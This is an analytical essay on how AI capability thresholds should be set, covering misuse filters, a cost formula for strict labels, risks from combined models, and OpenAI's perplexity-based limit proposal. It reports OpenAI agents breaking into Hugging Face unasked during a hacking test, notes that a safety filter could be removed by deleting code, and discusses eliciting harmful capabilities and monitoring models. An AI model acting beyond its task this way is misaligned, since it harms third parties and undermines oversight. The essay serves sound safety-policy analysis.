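Withdrawing the system or using the crude filter would be a bad mistake, but the precise filter is clearly worthwhile. So the objection that people can misuse anything is a good argument against blunt restrictions. It is a weaker argument against assessing the worst case, because without an assessment nobody would know that a precise filter was worth building.

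Precision is hard to achieve, though. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI classifier for AI-written text that caught 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. A misuse filter with the same error rates would have a Targetedness Ratio of about 2.9, and would be worth using only if the system did at least a third as much harm as good. Their examples of imprecise filters come from image generators. A ban on violent pictures misses a request for a horse lying in "a puddle of red liquid", while a ban on the word "breast" blocks requests for pictures of the breaststroke.

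Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on capabilities are warranted mainly when the harm is large, a targeted restriction is available, and it isn't enough to limit the damage after misuse or punish the person responsible. New toxins are a strong case for restriction because the harm is severe and hard to contain. Fraudulent email is a weaker case because a developer can hardly tell it apart from honest email, and email providers can stop much of it on arrival. They cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in filters.

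The same three conditions are a reasonable guide to which abilities deserve a worst-case threshold. Weapons-related abilities easily meet the first two, and may meet the third if access is restricted to the few people who need hazardous output. Persuasive writing does not meet all three, even if people can easily misuse it.

### Defence, availability and safeguards

Some abilities that enable attacks are also the best protection against those attacks. A model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal exploit them or help the owner repair them. Anderljung and Hazell point out that, if flawless code is possible, defenders could eventually become invulnerable. A strict classification that kept defenders from using the model could therefore increase the harm it was meant to prevent.

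Defenders can benefit from a dangerous capability too, which is a reason to be careful about what the label triggers. OpenAI labelled Astra Critical and still gave vetted defenders fuller access than the public. The benefit to defenders varies by field. A company can install a software patch overnight, but there is no similar fix to protect a population from a new toxin. Even in software, attackers can use a new flaw immediately, while a small hospital may take months to install the patch.

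Another objection is that only marginal risk, the increase over what is already available, should count. This is right up to a point, but the strictest versions of the test miss some dangerous models. The Frontier Model Forum describes outcome-based thresholds that depend on whether a model could "uniquely enable" a threat. Read literally, if two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model would cross the threshold because neither would be unique. Availability is also a matter of degree. Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting drug-discovery models would be worthwhile even if some misusers could train their own, because fewer people would then be able to cause harm.

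Finally, a developer's safeguards may be good enough to justify releasing a dangerous model, but they are poor evidence that the model isn't dangerous without them. It still matters what the model could do without them, because a developer builds strong safeguards when an assessment has shown that it needs them, and an assessment of intended use would give it little reason to build them. Safeguards can also be very easy to remove. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, a user could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

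### When a strict label is worth its cost

An assessor who isn't sure whether a system is dangerous still has to choose a label. Suppose that missing a dangerous system costs M and giving a harmless one an unneeded strict label costs F. If the probability of danger is p, the lenient label has an expected cost of p × M and the strict label has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The strict label is the better choice when

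p > F ÷ (F + M)

| Cost of missing a dangerous system (M) | Label strictly if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| One-ninth of F | 90% |
| Equal to F | 50% |
| 9 times F | 10% |
| 99 times F | 1% |
| 999 times F | 0.1% |
| 99,999 times F | 0.001% |

If M is 99 times F, the line is 1%. Suppose a hundred systems each have exactly a 1% chance of being dangerous. Labelling them all strictly would burden about 99 harmless systems to catch one dangerous one. The costs would just balance, even though the label would be wrong about 99 times out of 100. When one kind of mistake is so much worse than the other, a sensible rule produces many false alarms, so their number alone doesn't show that the rule is too strict.

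Intended-use labels are adequate when the probability of hidden danger is below the line. This can be because the worst misuse would do little harm. If a program that suggests pet names also suggested rude ones, M might be no larger than F, and an assessor would need to think such misuse more likely than not before choosing the strict label. The danger can also be extremely unlikely. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the weak recruitment program could give real help with a weapon. Even if missing this did 99,999 times as much harm as a false alarm, the line would be one in 100,000, ten times that chance.

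If a general assistant built on a leading model, by contrast, has a 5% chance of being dangerous before anyone has tested it, the strict label is justified whenever M is more than 19 times F. M very likely exceeds that for a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

The formula assumes that a strict label prevents all the harm and adds no burden when the system is dangerous. If the label instead prevents only a share e of the harm and imposes a burden of F whether or not the system is dangerous, the line becomes F ÷ (e × M). When M is 99 times F and the label prevents half the harm, the line rises from 1% to about 2%, which changes few decisions. But the label has to come before release to do much good. Once people have downloaded the weights, it might prevent only 1% of the harm, and then even certainty that the system is dangerous would not justify it.

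F also depends on what the label triggers. If the strict label brought duties ten times as costly, M would be only 9.9 times F and the line would rise from 1% to about 9%. Targeted restrictions that put less burden on harmless systems therefore let an assessor apply the strict label more readily under uncertainty.

A company making this calculation for itself may get a different answer from the public's, because it bears most of F through delays and lost sales, while the victims bear most of M. If the company would bear only a tenth of M, its threshold would be about 9% when the public's is 1%. It would then choose the lenient label for every system with a chance of being dangerous between 1% and 9%, even if everyone in the company were honest and careful.

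The calculation can also show when a worst-case test is worth running. Even a perfect test is worth no more than the smaller of the two expected losses in the calculation. If M is 99 times F, a test is worth up to 0.99F for a system with a 1% chance of being dangerous, but only about 0.0001F for one with a one-in-a-million chance. So it makes sense to screen systems with an inexpensive check first and run the worst-case test only on those it flags. The Frontier Model Forum thinks training compute is at best useful as an initial filter of this kind.

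Assessors still have to estimate M. One who overestimates it by a factor of ten will use a 1% cutoff when the right one is about 9%. But two people who use the formula and disagree about a label must at least say whether they disagree about the probability of danger, the harm, or the burden of being strict.

### Harm that no user asked for

The distinction between intended use and misuse assumes that a person decides what the system is for. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any user asking them to. Their intended use was to take a hacking test, so a description of that use would not have covered the break-in. The break-in was not adversarial misuse either, because nobody was trying to cause harm, and Anderljung and Hazell's definition of misuse explicitly excludes accidents.

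A threshold based on ability covers part of the risk that an agent causes harm unasked, since an agent that can't break into a company's network won't do it by accident. But testing whether a refusal-free variant can attack a network when asked doesn't show how often the model would attack one unasked, which could differ enormously between two models with the same score. Even a small tendency matters when a developer runs many agents. If one run in 10,000 goes beyond its assigned task, the developer should expect about ten such cases in 100,000 runs, possibly before it has any customers.

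The safeguards differ too. Identity checks and refusals help against malicious customers but do little about an agent in the developer's own test environment, where there is no malicious request to refuse. The developer has to limit what the agent can reach, watch what it does and be able to stop it. A label that covered this risk would need evidence about the model's behaviour as well as its ability, whichever kind of user the assessor assumed.

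### Combinations of models

Most thresholds apply to one model at a time, but a person misusing AI can use several. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, January 2026) reported that the outputs of a safeguarded model can increase another model's harmful capabilities. An assessor who tests two models separately could therefore label both correctly and still underestimate what a person could do with them together.

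A new model can add risk by making existing models more dangerous, even if its own answers are harmless, which complicates the objection about what is already available. A model that deserved a low label when its developer published the weights may not deserve it two years later, even if nobody has changed it. Developers can't test every combination, but they could reassess a published model when a much stronger one comes out. It is less clear who should be responsible when the two models come from different companies and each has followed its own framework.

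### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a way to set thresholds without assuming any use. Its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He also published OpenAI's scores, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

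A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity over N tokens is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Researchers also call this number the cross-entropy loss. A lower score means better predictions, and a perfect predictor would score 0. The table lists scores from Pachocki's post, as reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column converts each score into the typical probability the model assigned to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

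| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | About 50% | More such abilities expected, but OpenAI doesn't know which |

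Pachocki proposed common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. One possible milestone for this is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He warned that AI could help produce a surge of advances in training as soon as 2027, and that safety work probably wouldn't keep up.

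OpenAI adopted the idea on 30 November in a post that, according to Anews, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman co-wrote. It wants limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and these could loosen as safety methods improve. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it could monitor its model, because OpenAI has found more capable models harder to monitor. OpenAI also hopes shared standards will protect cautious companies. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether its rivals were following comparable standards.

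The proposal avoids several problems with both intended-use and worst-case definitions. A company can't improve its score by changing the model's stated intended use, and testers don't have to imagine an attacker. Developers measure perplexity before they train the model to refuse, so refusals don't affect the result. The limit would apply before release, and it might give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Unlike a limit on computing power, it would also cover a small model made very capable by efficient training.

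But perplexity doesn't show which harms a model makes possible. A score of 0.70 doesn't show whether a novice could get help with a pathogen, and OpenAI learned which abilities came with earlier scores only after it had built the models. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki as acknowledging that perplexity "does not directly correspond to a task we care about". To turn a score into a threshold, someone still has to judge how dangerous models with that score are likely to be, and they can't test this for scores that no model has reached.

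Perplexity also misses much of what makes recent models capable. It describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Later training teaches the model to reason through hard problems, which greatly increases its abilities without improving its score. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A safety limit set just below GPT-4's score could therefore have let through nearly three years of progress, which is the main reason not to rely on perplexity alone.

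Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its log-perplexity. Suppose two models each give a word a 25% chance. If the first model treats the word as one token, its log-perplexity is about 1.39. If the second splits the word into two tokens, its average log-perplexity per token is about 0.69, so it would look far more advanced even though its prediction is no better.

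Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's tokens and test data, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. It suggested measuring predictions per byte of text, so that results could be compared between models that split text differently. Companies would still need common test data that none of their models had trained on. OpenAI's figures come from tests on its private computer code, which it can't easily share with every rival. Results on code may also be a poor guide to ability in biology.

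The score also has a lower limit, because no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows where that limit is. Pachocki expects small improvements near it to correspond to large gains in intelligence. If so, evenly spaced thresholds would become more permissive as models approached the limit.

Anthropic's response was cautious but friendly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system for pacing AI development would have to make up for them. OpenAI doesn't claim that perplexity is enough by itself either. The more serious omission is that Pachocki's plan didn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure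 it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters.

Perplexity would probably work better as a screen than as a label. An unusually low score suggests that a model is more likely to be dangerous, which is a reason to run the expensive worst-case tests before anyone uses it widely. An ordinary score isn't enough reason to skip those tests, since later training or better tools may have made the model much more capable. Biological design tools would need a separate screen, because a model that predicts protein sequences has no meaningful score on OpenAI's code.
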